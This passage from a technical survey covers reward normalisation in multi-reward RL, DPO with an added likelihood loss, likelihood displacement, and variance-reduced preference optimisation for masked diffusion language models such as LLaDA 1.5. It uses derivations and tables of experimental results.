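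It is unclear whether a nearly constant score should count for less. Under GDPO, a reward influences only the groups in which it varies, so Zheng and colleagues give more weight to rewards that vary in few groups. Suppose 99% of responses meet a length limit, 50% are correct, and these rates are the same for every prompt. With groups of 16, SAW gives length a weight of 0.18 and correctness 1.82, whereas their rule multiplies the length reward by about 2.6.

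On DeepSeek-R1-7B, this rule reached 99% compliance with the length limit at step 50, compared with step 142 for GDPO. Accuracy at step 50 was 56.0%, compared with 57.5% for GDPO and 58.3% for a version that enlarged only positive advantages. Whether a rare deviation deserves more or less weight depends on the scorer. A response over the length limit is a real failure, but a judge that gives 9 where it usually gives 10 may be inconsistent.

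### The weight of the likelihood term

All these methods balance reward scores against one another, but none of them sets the likelihood-loss weight $\lambda$ or the KL coefficient. Liu and colleagues fixed the KL coefficient separately, at 0.001 for tool calling and 0.0005 for mathematics and code.

However, changing the scale of the advantages changes the effect of $\lambda$, just as switching from RLOO to GRPO does. Doubling every advantage has the same effect on the balance between the two objectives as halving $\lambda$, even with Adam.

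GDPO's batch step makes $\lambda$ easier to set because the advantages keep a standard deviation of 1 over the batch even if developers add a reward or multiply all the reward weights by ten. But the balance between the reward and likelihood terms can still drift during training. Suppose every group has differences in reward at first, and later only a quarter of them do, with those groups otherwise unchanged. With GRPO, the average reward gradient falls to a quarter, so at a fixed $\lambda$ the relative weight of the likelihood term quadruples. With GDPO, the batch step doubles the remaining nonzero advantages, so the gradient falls only to a half and the relative weight of the likelihood term doubles.

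CorrGRPO changes the scale much more. It keeps GRPO's weighted sum of rewards but divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards. If its seven coding rewards were all 0 or 1, always agreed, and half the responses earned them, the advantages would be about 0.11 in magnitude, compared with 1 under GRPO. A likelihood term with an unchanged $\lambda$ would then count about nine times as much relative to the rewards.

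In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined separate reward normalisation with a likelihood loss. They trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which can fill in several tokens at once, with one reward for correct answers and one for speed. The likelihood loss, with weight $\lambda = 0.1$ ($\mu$ in their notation), raised the probability of the model's own correct responses. Accuracy on GSM8K was 90.3% with the full method, 85.3% without separate normalisation and 80.7% without the likelihood loss. Balancing the two rewards did not make the likelihood loss unnecessary, perhaps because that loss acts as an extra reward for correctness that the normalisation can't shrink.

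The best version averaged the policy loss within each response and the likelihood loss over all tokens. Averaging the policy loss over all tokens as well, with the same coefficients, lowered accuracy to 80.0%, about as much as removing the likelihood loss did.

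## DPO with an added likelihood loss

The methods described so far generate new responses during training. DPO instead learns from a fixed collection of pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. This removes the noise of sampling responses, but a DPO update can make the chosen response less likely. Developers often add a likelihood loss on the chosen response to prevent that drop. The balance between the two losses shifts during training, even when their coefficients are fixed.

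### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The usual loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The policy can therefore take the reward model's place in that loss. Define the margin as

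$$M=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}.$$

The DPO loss for one pair is $\log(1+e^{-\beta M})$. With $g_+$ and $g_-$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, training moves the weights along

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\beta c\,(g_+-g_-),\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta M}}.$$

The factor $c$ is 0.5 when the policy equals the reference model and falls towards zero as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly get less weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor.

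This gradient is deterministic for a given batch and set of weights. The code runs both responses through the two models and differentiates, much as it does for a likelihood loss. Diffusion language models are an exception because their log-probabilities can only be estimated. The remaining variance comes from sampling the pairs and from errors in their labels.

Suppose a labeller picks the worse response with probability $q$, and let $y^+$ be the response that is really better. A wrong label swaps the two responses, which changes the coefficient of $g_+-g_-$ from $\beta c$ to $-\beta(1-c)$. Over random labels, the coefficient has

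$$\text{mean }\;\beta(c-q),\qquad\text{variance }\;\beta^2q(1-q).$$

With $q=0.2$, the mean and standard deviation at the start of training are $0.3\beta$ and $0.4\beta$. A pair usually has one label, which stays the same on every pass, so repeated passes do not average out the error. If the policy learns the right ranking from other pairs, the coefficient of a correctly labelled pair shrinks towards zero while that of a mislabelled pair grows towards $\beta$. Labelling errors can therefore dominate the gradient late in training.

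When an AI judge labels the pairs, its probabilities can serve as soft labels, as in Constitutional AI. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the two possible orders, weighting their losses by those probabilities gives the mean coefficient directly, without the variance from sampling a single label.

AI-labelled pairs can be nearly identical. In UltraFeedback, a dataset used in many DPO experiments, several language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 picks the chosen and rejected responses. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows one pair in which both answers are "Female." This pair is harmless because $g_+=g_-$ and the gradient is zero. In another pair, the chosen answer differs from the rejected one only by calling Dan "the protagonist" and adding the word "a". Pairs like this can cause the chosen response to lose probability.

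### How the chosen response loses probability

Both responses in a pair can lose probability while the margin rises, as long as the rejected one loses more, because a language model can shift probability to other responses. If the policy had only two possible responses, raising the margin would always make the chosen one more likely.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the cause gradient entanglement. After a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probabilities change by approximately

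$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)\approx\eta\beta c\big(\|g_+\|^2-\langle g_+,g_-\rangle\big),$$
$$\Delta\log\pi(y^-)\approx\eta\beta c\big(\langle g_+,g_-\rangle-\|g_-\|^2\big).$$

The inner product $\langle g_+,g_-\rangle$ is large when the two gradients have large norms and point in similar directions. The chosen response gains probability only if $\|g_+\|^2$ exceeds the inner product, and the rejected response loses probability only if $\|g_-\|^2$ exceeds it. The margin grows either way, because its change is proportional to $\|g_+-g_-\|^2$.

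Suppose $g_+$ has length 1, $g_-$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their inner product is 1.6. The chosen log-probability then changes in proportion to $1-1.6=-0.6$ and the rejected one in proportion to $1.6-4=-2.4$. Both fall, while the margin between them grows in proportion to 1.8. Yuan and colleagues often observed a longer gradient for the rejected response, which makes this outcome more likely. If the chosen gradient is much longer, both responses can gain probability.

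Text shared by the two responses makes the inner product large. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short statements. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both responses continued with the word "sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared phrase was longer. DPO lowers the probability of the shared words after the rejected label, which also lowers their probability after the chosen label because the network handles the two contexts similarly.

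Yang and colleagues measured these quantities in Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback, after supervised training and before DPO. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of test pairs, though a positive value alone does not guarantee that the chosen response's likelihood will fall. For about 18% of pairs, the inner product was at least $\|g_-\|^2$, so a DPO step on only one of those pairs would not lower the rejected response's likelihood.

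### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduce the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for the fall in the chosen response's probability. The fall is harmless if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good. To see where the probability goes, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

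| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |

Training a model to prefer one way of saying no over another could therefore make it say yes. Yuan and colleagues had proved that the chosen response's probability rises when responses are one token long, but their proof assumes that training changes only the last layer and that the policy initially gives equal probability to each token in a set. Razin and colleagues trained models that already gave the chosen word a high probability, and their analysis allows the network's internal representations to change.

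The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This could happen when both responses in a pair are refusals. Lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other, and some of the lost probability can go to answers that comply.

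They score each pair for this risk using the network's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. They sum these vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's summed vector. The score has the same form as the gradient condition but needs no backward pass. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a likelihood loss did.

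DPO can also shift probability to a response that appears in no training pair. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a small Qwen model for $11\times12$ and trained it on five correct and five incorrect responses, leaving out the model's most probable response. DPO made the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but it also made the omitted response more likely.

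A falling log-probability does not always mean a worse model. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a model trained with a variant of DPO kept improving over several rounds while the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell.

### How large the likelihood weight must be

Add a likelihood loss on the chosen response with coefficient $\lambda$, averaged over its $T$ tokens. Its gradient has the weight $a=\lambda/T$, or $a=\lambda$ if the code sums over tokens. The combined direction is

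$$(\beta c+a)\,g_+-\beta c\,g_-.$$

The chosen response gains probability if the inner product of this direction with $g_+$ is positive, which requires

$$a>\beta c\left(\frac{\langle g_+,g_-\rangle}{\|g_+\|^2}-1\right).$$

When the inner product is positive, the rejected response still loses probability only if

$$a<\beta c\left(\frac{\|g_-\|^2}{\langle g_+,g_-\rangle}-1\right).$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=0.5$, the gradients in the example above require $a$ to be between 0.03 and 0.075. For a response of 200 tokens, $\lambda$ must then be between 6 and 15 if the likelihood loss is averaged over tokens. Below that range both responses become less likely, and above it both become more likely. If the inner product exceeded $\|g_+\|^2$ by only 2%, a $\lambda$ of 0.2 would be just enough to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. A small likelihood term can therefore reverse the change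 in the chosen response's likelihood when the two parts of the DPO gradient nearly cancel, but not when the rejected gradient is much longer than the chosen one.

Yuan and colleagues suggest weighting the two gradients so that the ratio of $g_+$'s coefficient to $g_-$'s equals $\|g_-\|/\|g_+\|$. In the example, this requires $a=0.05$ at the start, which is within the range. As the margin grows, $c$ falls and both limits fall with it, so $a$ should also fall instead of staying fixed.

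The added term also affects the variance in a more complicated way than a loss on separate text would, because the DPO and likelihood losses use the same chosen response. Their gradients are therefore correlated, and the variance of their sum depends on their covariance as well as their separate variances.

### Iterative RPO and Llama 3

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) added the likelihood loss to DPO for reasoning problems. Their method, Iterative RPO, starts from Llama-2-70B-Chat. The model generated 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to make ten pairs per problem. The model trained on these pairs then generated the solutions for the next round and served as its reference model. They set $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ ($\alpha$ in their notation) and averaged the log-probability over tokens.

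They used similar settings for science questions from ARC-Challenge and competition problems from MATH. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Likelihood loss on chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Likelihood loss first, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| Both losses together, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
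| Both losses together, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Removing the likelihood loss from the first round lowered the GSM8K score by 11.3 points. Applying it before DPO did not help on GSM8K, so the benefit came from training on both losses at once. The likelihood loss alone gave most of the first-round gain on MATH, while DPO alone gave most of it on ARC-Challenge. On GSM8K, the two together gained 17.5 points, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains.

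Changes in the solutions' log-probabilities may explain why both losses were useful. On GSM8K, DPO alone lowered the log-probabilities of the chosen solutions, and the likelihood loss alone raised those of the rejected solutions almost as much as those of the chosen ones. Training on both losses made the chosen solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Most of these solutions came from the model itself and already had reasonably high probabilities. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the likelihood loss is needed when the pairs come from other models.

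Meta then added a likelihood loss on chosen responses, with a coefficient of 0.2, when it trained Llama 3 with DPO in 2024. *AIPO* cites both projects as precedents for its own length-averaged term. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the corresponding setting in TRL, a common training library, weights both losses at 1. Equal weights do not make the gradients equal, because the DPO gradient also contains the factor $\beta c$ and the likelihood gradient may contain $1/T$.

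### The likelihood loss as protection against over-optimisation

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a different reason for the same loss: it limits how far the policy can exploit errors in a reward estimated from a finite set of comparisons. The paper looks for the policy that does best against a pessimistic reward model, one that lowers the policy's score as far as the comparisons reasonably allow. The policy maximises

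$$\min_r\Big\{\omega\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+L_D(r)\Big\},$$

where $y$ comes from the policy, $y_0$ comes from a fixed baseline policy, $L_D$ is the reward model's loss on the pairs, and $\omega$ ($\eta$ in the paper) sets the degree of pessimism.

If the maximum and minimum can change places, the likelihood loss follows from the formula for the reward given earlier. For any $r$, the best policy's reward minus its KL penalty averages $\beta\log Z(x)$. The reward of a baseline response is $\beta\log(\pi(y_0|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0|x))+\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting one from the other removes $Z$, and $L_D$ becomes the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, what remains to minimise is

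$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)-\omega\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y_0|x)\big].$$

This objective is DPO plus a likelihood loss with $\lambda=\omega\beta$. If the baseline responses are the chosen ones, it has the same form as the loss in Iterative RPO, except that it sums the log-probability over tokens, whereas Pang and colleagues averaged it. Averaging therefore applies less pessimism to long responses.

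On this account, the likelihood loss is useful even if the chosen response never loses probability, because it keeps the policy near responses that the comparisons cover. The coefficient should then depend on how uncertain the rewards are, whereas the earlier condition depends on the angle between the gradients and their lengths, so one coefficient may not suit both purposes.

### How the balance drifts

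With $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda=0.2$ and 200 tokens, the likelihood coefficient is $0.2/200=0.001$ throughout training. The preference coefficient starts at $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, which is 50 times as large, but shrinks as the margin grows. The last two columns of the table use the gradients from the earlier example and assume that their lengths and the angle between them stay the same.

| $\beta M$ | Preference coefficient | Preference ÷ likelihood | Chosen response | Rejected response |
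|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 50 | falls | falls |
| 2 | 0.012 | 12 | falls | falls |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 1.8 | falls slightly | falls |
| 4.6 | 0.0010 | 1.0 | rises | falls |
| 5 | 0.00067 | 0.67 | rises | barely changes |
| 5.5 | 0.00041 | 0.41 | rises | rises |

A $\beta M$ of 5 is a difference of 50 in log-probability. If that difference came entirely from a rejected response of 200 tokens, each token would have lost 0.25 in log-probability on average, or 22% of its probability.

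In this example, the likelihood term is too weak early on to keep the chosen response's log-probability from falling, but later it is strong enough to raise the rejected response's log-probability. On its own, the likelihood term raises the rejected response's log-probability faster than the chosen response's, which shrinks the margin. At a $\beta M$ of about 5.7, this would cancel the effect of the preference term and the margin would stop growing.

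These coefficients apply to a single pair. If half the pairs in a batch have a $\beta M$ of 5 and the rest are at zero, the average preference coefficient is 25 times the likelihood coefficient. The preference gradient then comes mostly from pairs that the policy has not learned, including mislabelled ones, while the likelihood loss weights all pairs equally. When the two responses are similar, the preference term is also smaller than its coefficient suggests. If their gradients have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99, $g_+-g_-$ has a length of 0.14, which reduces the initial ratio from 50 to 7.

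In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) conclude that the likelihood term increasingly dominates. They write the total coefficient of $g_+$ as $\beta c+\lambda$, so with $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ the likelihood part is at least ten times the preference part. This formula assumes that the likelihood loss is summed over tokens. If the loss is averaged over 200 tokens instead, the likelihood coefficient is 0.005. The preference term then starts ten times stronger, and the likelihood term overtakes it only late in training, once $\beta M$ passes 2.9.

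The length of training also matters. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO with the likelihood loss pushed the chosen responses towards a probability of 100% and moved the model far from the reference, as plain DPO also did. This is expected after so many passes, when the margins are large. Pang and colleagues trained for at most about one and a half passes per round on GSM8K. They also made the latest model the reference at the start of each new round, which reset every margin to zero and restored the preference term's initial advantage.

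Both experiments used AdamW, which compensates for a shrinking total gradient. A likelihood gradient that had little influence early in training can therefore produce nearly full-sized updates later.

### Alternatives to a fixed likelihood loss

Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO (BDPO) limits how much the policy can reduce the loss by lowering the rejected response's probability. It replaces the policy's probability of that response in the loss with an equal mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. Even if the policy never produces the rejected response, the mixture is still half the reference probability, so the rejected response can add at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the margin. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. Once the rejected response is rare, BDPO behaves like a likelihood loss whose weight falls as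 the margin grows.

They compared it with DPO, DPO plus a likelihood loss, and DPOP, which penalises the policy only when it assigns the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does. The table shows scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and on GSM8K.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
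| DPO plus likelihood loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO scored highest in every column, but each figure comes from a single training run and most of the gaps are small. The likelihood loss helped slightly on IFEval and did not help on GSM8K, whereas it had a large effect in Iterative RPO. Cho and colleagues took their mathematics pairs from an existing dataset and had already trained the model on the chosen responses, so the model had less left to learn from the likelihood loss.

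Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ below 1. The update is then proportional to $g_+-f g_-$, so the chosen response's likelihood rises if $f\langle g_+,g_-\rangle<\|g_+\|^2$. In the earlier example, this requires $f<0.625$. Unlike a likelihood loss with a fixed weight, $f$ keeps the ratio between the coefficients of $g_+$ and $g_-$ constant during training. Yang and colleagues show that a smaller $f$ raises the chosen response's likelihood more but usually slows the growth of the margin, and they recommend a value close to 1. In the example, such a value would be too high to raise the chosen response's likelihood.

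*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) drops the reference model and combines three terms. The first raises the likelihood of the chosen response, the second keeps the tokens of the rejected response from becoming too improbable, and the third widens the gap between the two responses until it reaches a fixed limit. In the paper's analysis, which uses log-probabilities averaged over tokens, the third term's coefficient on the chosen response is about twelve times that of the likelihood term when the gap is zero. It falls to zero once the gap reaches 1.5, leaving only the first two terms.

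Removing the term on the chosen response lowered Gemma3-4B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, it fell from 13.1 to 11.1, compared with 11.8 for DPO. SLIME scored higher than DPO on both tests with Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B, though its lead on Arena-Hard was within the reported uncertainty. With Llama3.2-3B, SLIME scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench but lower on Arena-Hard, at 9.7 against 11.1. All the models had 3 to 4 billion parameters.

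*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term that preserves the total length-normalised probability of the chosen and rejected responses. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reports relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval2, a test of instruction following, and more than 9% on general benchmarks. It also finds that a few outlier tokens account for much of the change in likelihood, and gives this as the reason DPO can improve a model's answers while making the chosen responses less likely. A likelihood loss averaged over the whole response weights all tokens equally, including the many that DPO hardly affects.

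## LLaDA 1.5: when the likelihood must itself be estimated

A masked diffusion language model has to estimate the log-probability of a fixed response by random sampling. This sampling adds noise to DPO's preference score for a pair, even when the label is correct, and to a likelihood loss on the chosen response.

### How a masked diffusion model fills in text

A masked diffusion model starts with a response of only mask symbols. At each step, the network predicts the token behind every mask, and the code keeps some predictions and leaves the other positions masked. This repeats until no masks remain. Developers train the network by hiding a random share of the tokens in real text and raising the log-probability it assigns to them.

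The model can produce the same response by filling in its tokens in many orders, and the response's probability is an average over all of them. Suppose a two-token response has probability 0.32 if the model fills in the left token first and 0.08 if it fills in the right token first. If both orders are equally likely, the response's probability is 0.20. A ten-token response has about 3.6 million orders, so calculating the exact probability is infeasible for longer text.

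Developers use the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead, which averages the logarithms of these probabilities. In the example, the average of $\log0.32$ and $\log0.08$ is −1.83, whereas the true log-probability, $\log0.20$, is −1.61. The bound is exact only if every order gives the same probability. For a response of $T$ tokens, it equals

$$B_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{j}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{masks}}\Big[\frac{T}{j}\sum_{i\text{ masked}}\log p_\theta(y_i\,|\,\text{visible tokens},x)\Big].$$

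To estimate it, the code draws a number $j$ between 1 and $T$, hides $j$ random tokens, and runs the network once to get their log-probabilities. The factor $T/j$ scales their sum up to the whole response.

One such draw gives a very rough estimate. In a 200-token response, 20 hidden tokens are easy to guess from the other 180, and their log-probabilities might add up to −6, which gives an estimate of −60. With 180 hidden tokens, the sum might be −270, which gives an estimate of −300.

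### Four estimates inside the DPO loss

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, applied DPO to LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They replaced each log-probability in the loss with an ELBO, so that $\beta M$ becomes

$$s=\beta\big[B_\theta(y^+)-B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)\big]-\beta\big[B_\theta(y^-)-B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)\big].$$

Each of the four estimates has the right mean, so the estimated score $\hat s$ does too. But the loss, $\log(1+e^{-\hat s})$, is a curved function of the score, and the average of a curved function differs from its value at the average. Suppose the true score is 2 and the estimate is either −1 or 5, with equal probability:

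| Score used in the loss | Average loss | Average weight $c$ on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The true score, 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| One noisy estimate | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| The average of four noisy estimates | 0.26 | 0.19 |

A larger batch does not remove this bias, so the code has to average the estimates before it applies the loss. If the noise is symmetric, it pulls the average weight towards 0.5, so the policy keeps making large updates on pairs it already ranks correctly. With a likelihood loss added, the preference term would stay strong for longer than in a model that computes likelihoods exactly. The likelihood loss, $-B_\theta(y^+)$, is linear in the estimate, so random masks give it variance but no bias.

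Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias of the loss is at most the standard deviation of $\hat s$, averaged over pairs, and that random masking adds at most $4\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)]$ to the variance of one pair's loss. These bounds are loose, and in the example they are 3 and 36, while the actual bias is 0.53 and the actual variance is 0.43. But they guarantee that both errors are small when the variance of $\hat s$ is small enough.

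### Three ways to reduce the noise

Variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), the method introduced in LLaDA 1.5, first increases the number of draws per ELBO estimate, to eight by default. The variance of each estimate is inversely proportional to the number of draws, but eight draws take eight times the computation of one. LLaDA 1.5 reports that training took about 405 GPU-hours, less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining.

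The second change concerns how to spend those draws. With $n_t$ masking levels and $n_m$ masked versions of the text at each level, the variance of an estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat B)=\frac{V_{\text{level}}}{n_t}+\frac{V_{\text{mask}}}{n_t\,n_m},$$

where $V_{\text{level}}$ measures how much the average estimate differs between levels, and $V_{\text{mask}}$ how much the choice of hidden tokens matters within a level. The cost depends on $n_tn_m$, so it is best to use a new level for every draw. If $V_{\text{level}}=3$ and $V_{\text{mask}}=1$, four draws at different levels give a variance of 1, and four at the same level give 3.25.

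Finally, the policy and the reference model score the same masked texts. The loss only uses the difference between their estimates, $a$ and $b$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\big((a-\bar a)-(b-\bar b)\big)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

The covariance is zero when the two estimates use independent draws. Sharing draws makes it positive, because a draw that hides hard-to-guess tokens lowers both estimates, and most of the error cancels in the difference. If both variances are $v$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2v(1-\rho)$, so a correlation of 0.99 reduces it a hundredfold compared with independent draws. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, though that term usually means pairing draws with opposite errors. Sharing draws is more often called the method of common random numbers.

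Sharing reduces the noise in the weight $c$ but not in the gradients $g_+$ and $g_-$, because the frozen reference model does not contribute to them. Using more draws and more masking levels reduces the noise in both the weight and the gradients.

### The fall in variance and the gain in scores

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA on 350,000 preference pairs with $\beta=0.2$ and varied one setting at a time. The row with eight levels shows the released model, LLaDA 1.5.

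| Levels × masks per level | Shared draws | Variance of score | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
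| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

Sharing draws reduced the variance of the score about a thousandfold. If the policy's and the reference model's estimates are equally noisy, this implies a correlation of about 0.999 between them. In theory, going from one level to four should divide the variance by four for a fixed policy, but it fell by a factor of 20. Zhu and colleagues measured the variance on 128 pairs with eight repeats each, so a few very noisy pairs could distort the result. Their gradient figures come from a single layer of the network.

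Task scores changed far less than the variance of $\hat s$. Without shared draws, $\hat s$ has a standard deviation of about 47, so the weight $c$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Which pairs contribute to the gradient is then almost random, but $c$ is never negative, so the noise cannot reverse a preference. This probably explains why the variance of the gradient rose only fourfold and GSM8K fell by only 0.8 points. HumanEval fell by 4.2 points, but that is seven of its 164 programming problems. The Arena-Hard score was highest in the noisiest run, perhaps because separate draws expose the model to more varied masks, as Zhu and colleagues suggest.

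Only part of LLaDA 1.5's improvement over LLaDA comes from variance reduction. On GSM8K, DPO with a single shared draw gained 1.5 points, and using eight draws added another 3.2. On Arena-Hard, the corresponding gains were 3.5 and 0.8. Using eight draws also takes eight times as much computation, and the experiments do not test other uses of that computation, such as training on more pairs. The score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, fell from 37.0 to 35.7.

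*See Every Block Once* (He, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2026) retested LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 under its own conditions. LLaDA 1.5 scored higher on GSM8K (78.7% against 76.3%) and HumanEval (32.9% against 27.4%), but slightly lower on Countdown and Sudoku puzzles.

### Labels without pairs

A user who clicks "good" or "bad" labels one response and provides no second one to compare it with. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from such labels. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted it to diffusion models as ELBO-KTO. With $\hat r_i=\hat B_\theta(y_i)-\hat B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i)$, the loss for one response is

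$$\frac{w_i}{1+e^{\beta z_i(\hat r_i-\bar r)}},$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one, $w_i$ is a weight for each kind of label, and $\bar r$ is the mean of $\hat r$ over the batch. Ordinary KTO subtracts an estimate of the KL divergence instead, which would be very expensive here.

Jindal and colleagues prove that, among baselines that are the same for the whole batch, the batch mean minimises the noise in $\hat r_i-\bar r$. Unlike a baseline in REINFORCE, it also changes the average gradient, because it is inside a nonlinear function. Their bias bound omits this change because it compares the loss with a target that already includes the batch mean. As with VRPO, the bound shrinks with the noise, so they also use separate masking levels and shared draws. Each example needs half as many passes through the networks as a DPO pair.

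An AI judge preferred the resulting model to LLaDA at adjusted rates of 65.9% and 62.3% when the model was trained on each of two datasets. These rates measure the benefit of the preference training as a whole, not of the variance reduction alone.

### The KL penalty with estimated likelihoods

RL on diffusion models needs the same estimates for its importance ratios and its KL penalty. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* treats the whole response as one action and uses the response's ELBO in place of its log-probability. The raw importance ratio is unusable because it is exponential in the change in the ELBO. If the ELBO of a 256-token response rises by 20, the ratio is $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Dividing the change by the response length before exponentiating gives a ratio of 1.08.

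The paper compares KL estimators on Sudoku, with each one placed in the loss. With $k_1$, the reward fluctuated sharply and then fell to zero. With $k_3$ it stayed low, and with $k_2$ it rose steadily to the highest level. The paper attributes the low reward with $k_3$ to that estimator's exponential, whose effect is made worse by random masks. Let $\hat D=\hat B_\theta-\hat B_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the estimated log-ratio. If its error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3, the average of $e^{-\hat D}$ is too large by a factor of $e^{4.5}$, or about 90.

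The $k_2$ penalty is not unbiased here either. Its average over random masks is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\hat D^2\big]=\tfrac12D^2+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\hat D),$$

so its gradient also pushes the policy to make the estimate less noisy, which has nothing to do with staying near the reference model. Sharing draws makes this extra term smaller. Multiplying two independent estimates of $D$ would remove it, at the cost of a second set of draws.

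### Tests and replacements in 2026

Developers have continued to use ELBO-based preference training. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters, trained with this form of DPO on 1.5 million pairs. *DIFFA-2* (2026) applies VRPO, with four draws and shared masks, to a model that answers questions about audio.

He and colleagues provide a cleaner test of whether lower variance improves a model. Many diffusion models now generate text in blocks from left to right, and a common estimator picks a random block for each draw. With four blocks and four draws, it misses at least one block 91% of the time. He and colleagues instead evaluate every block exactly once. This extends VRPO's idea of spreading the draws by removing the variance between blocks, which leaves only the variance within them. The objective and the number of draws stay the same.

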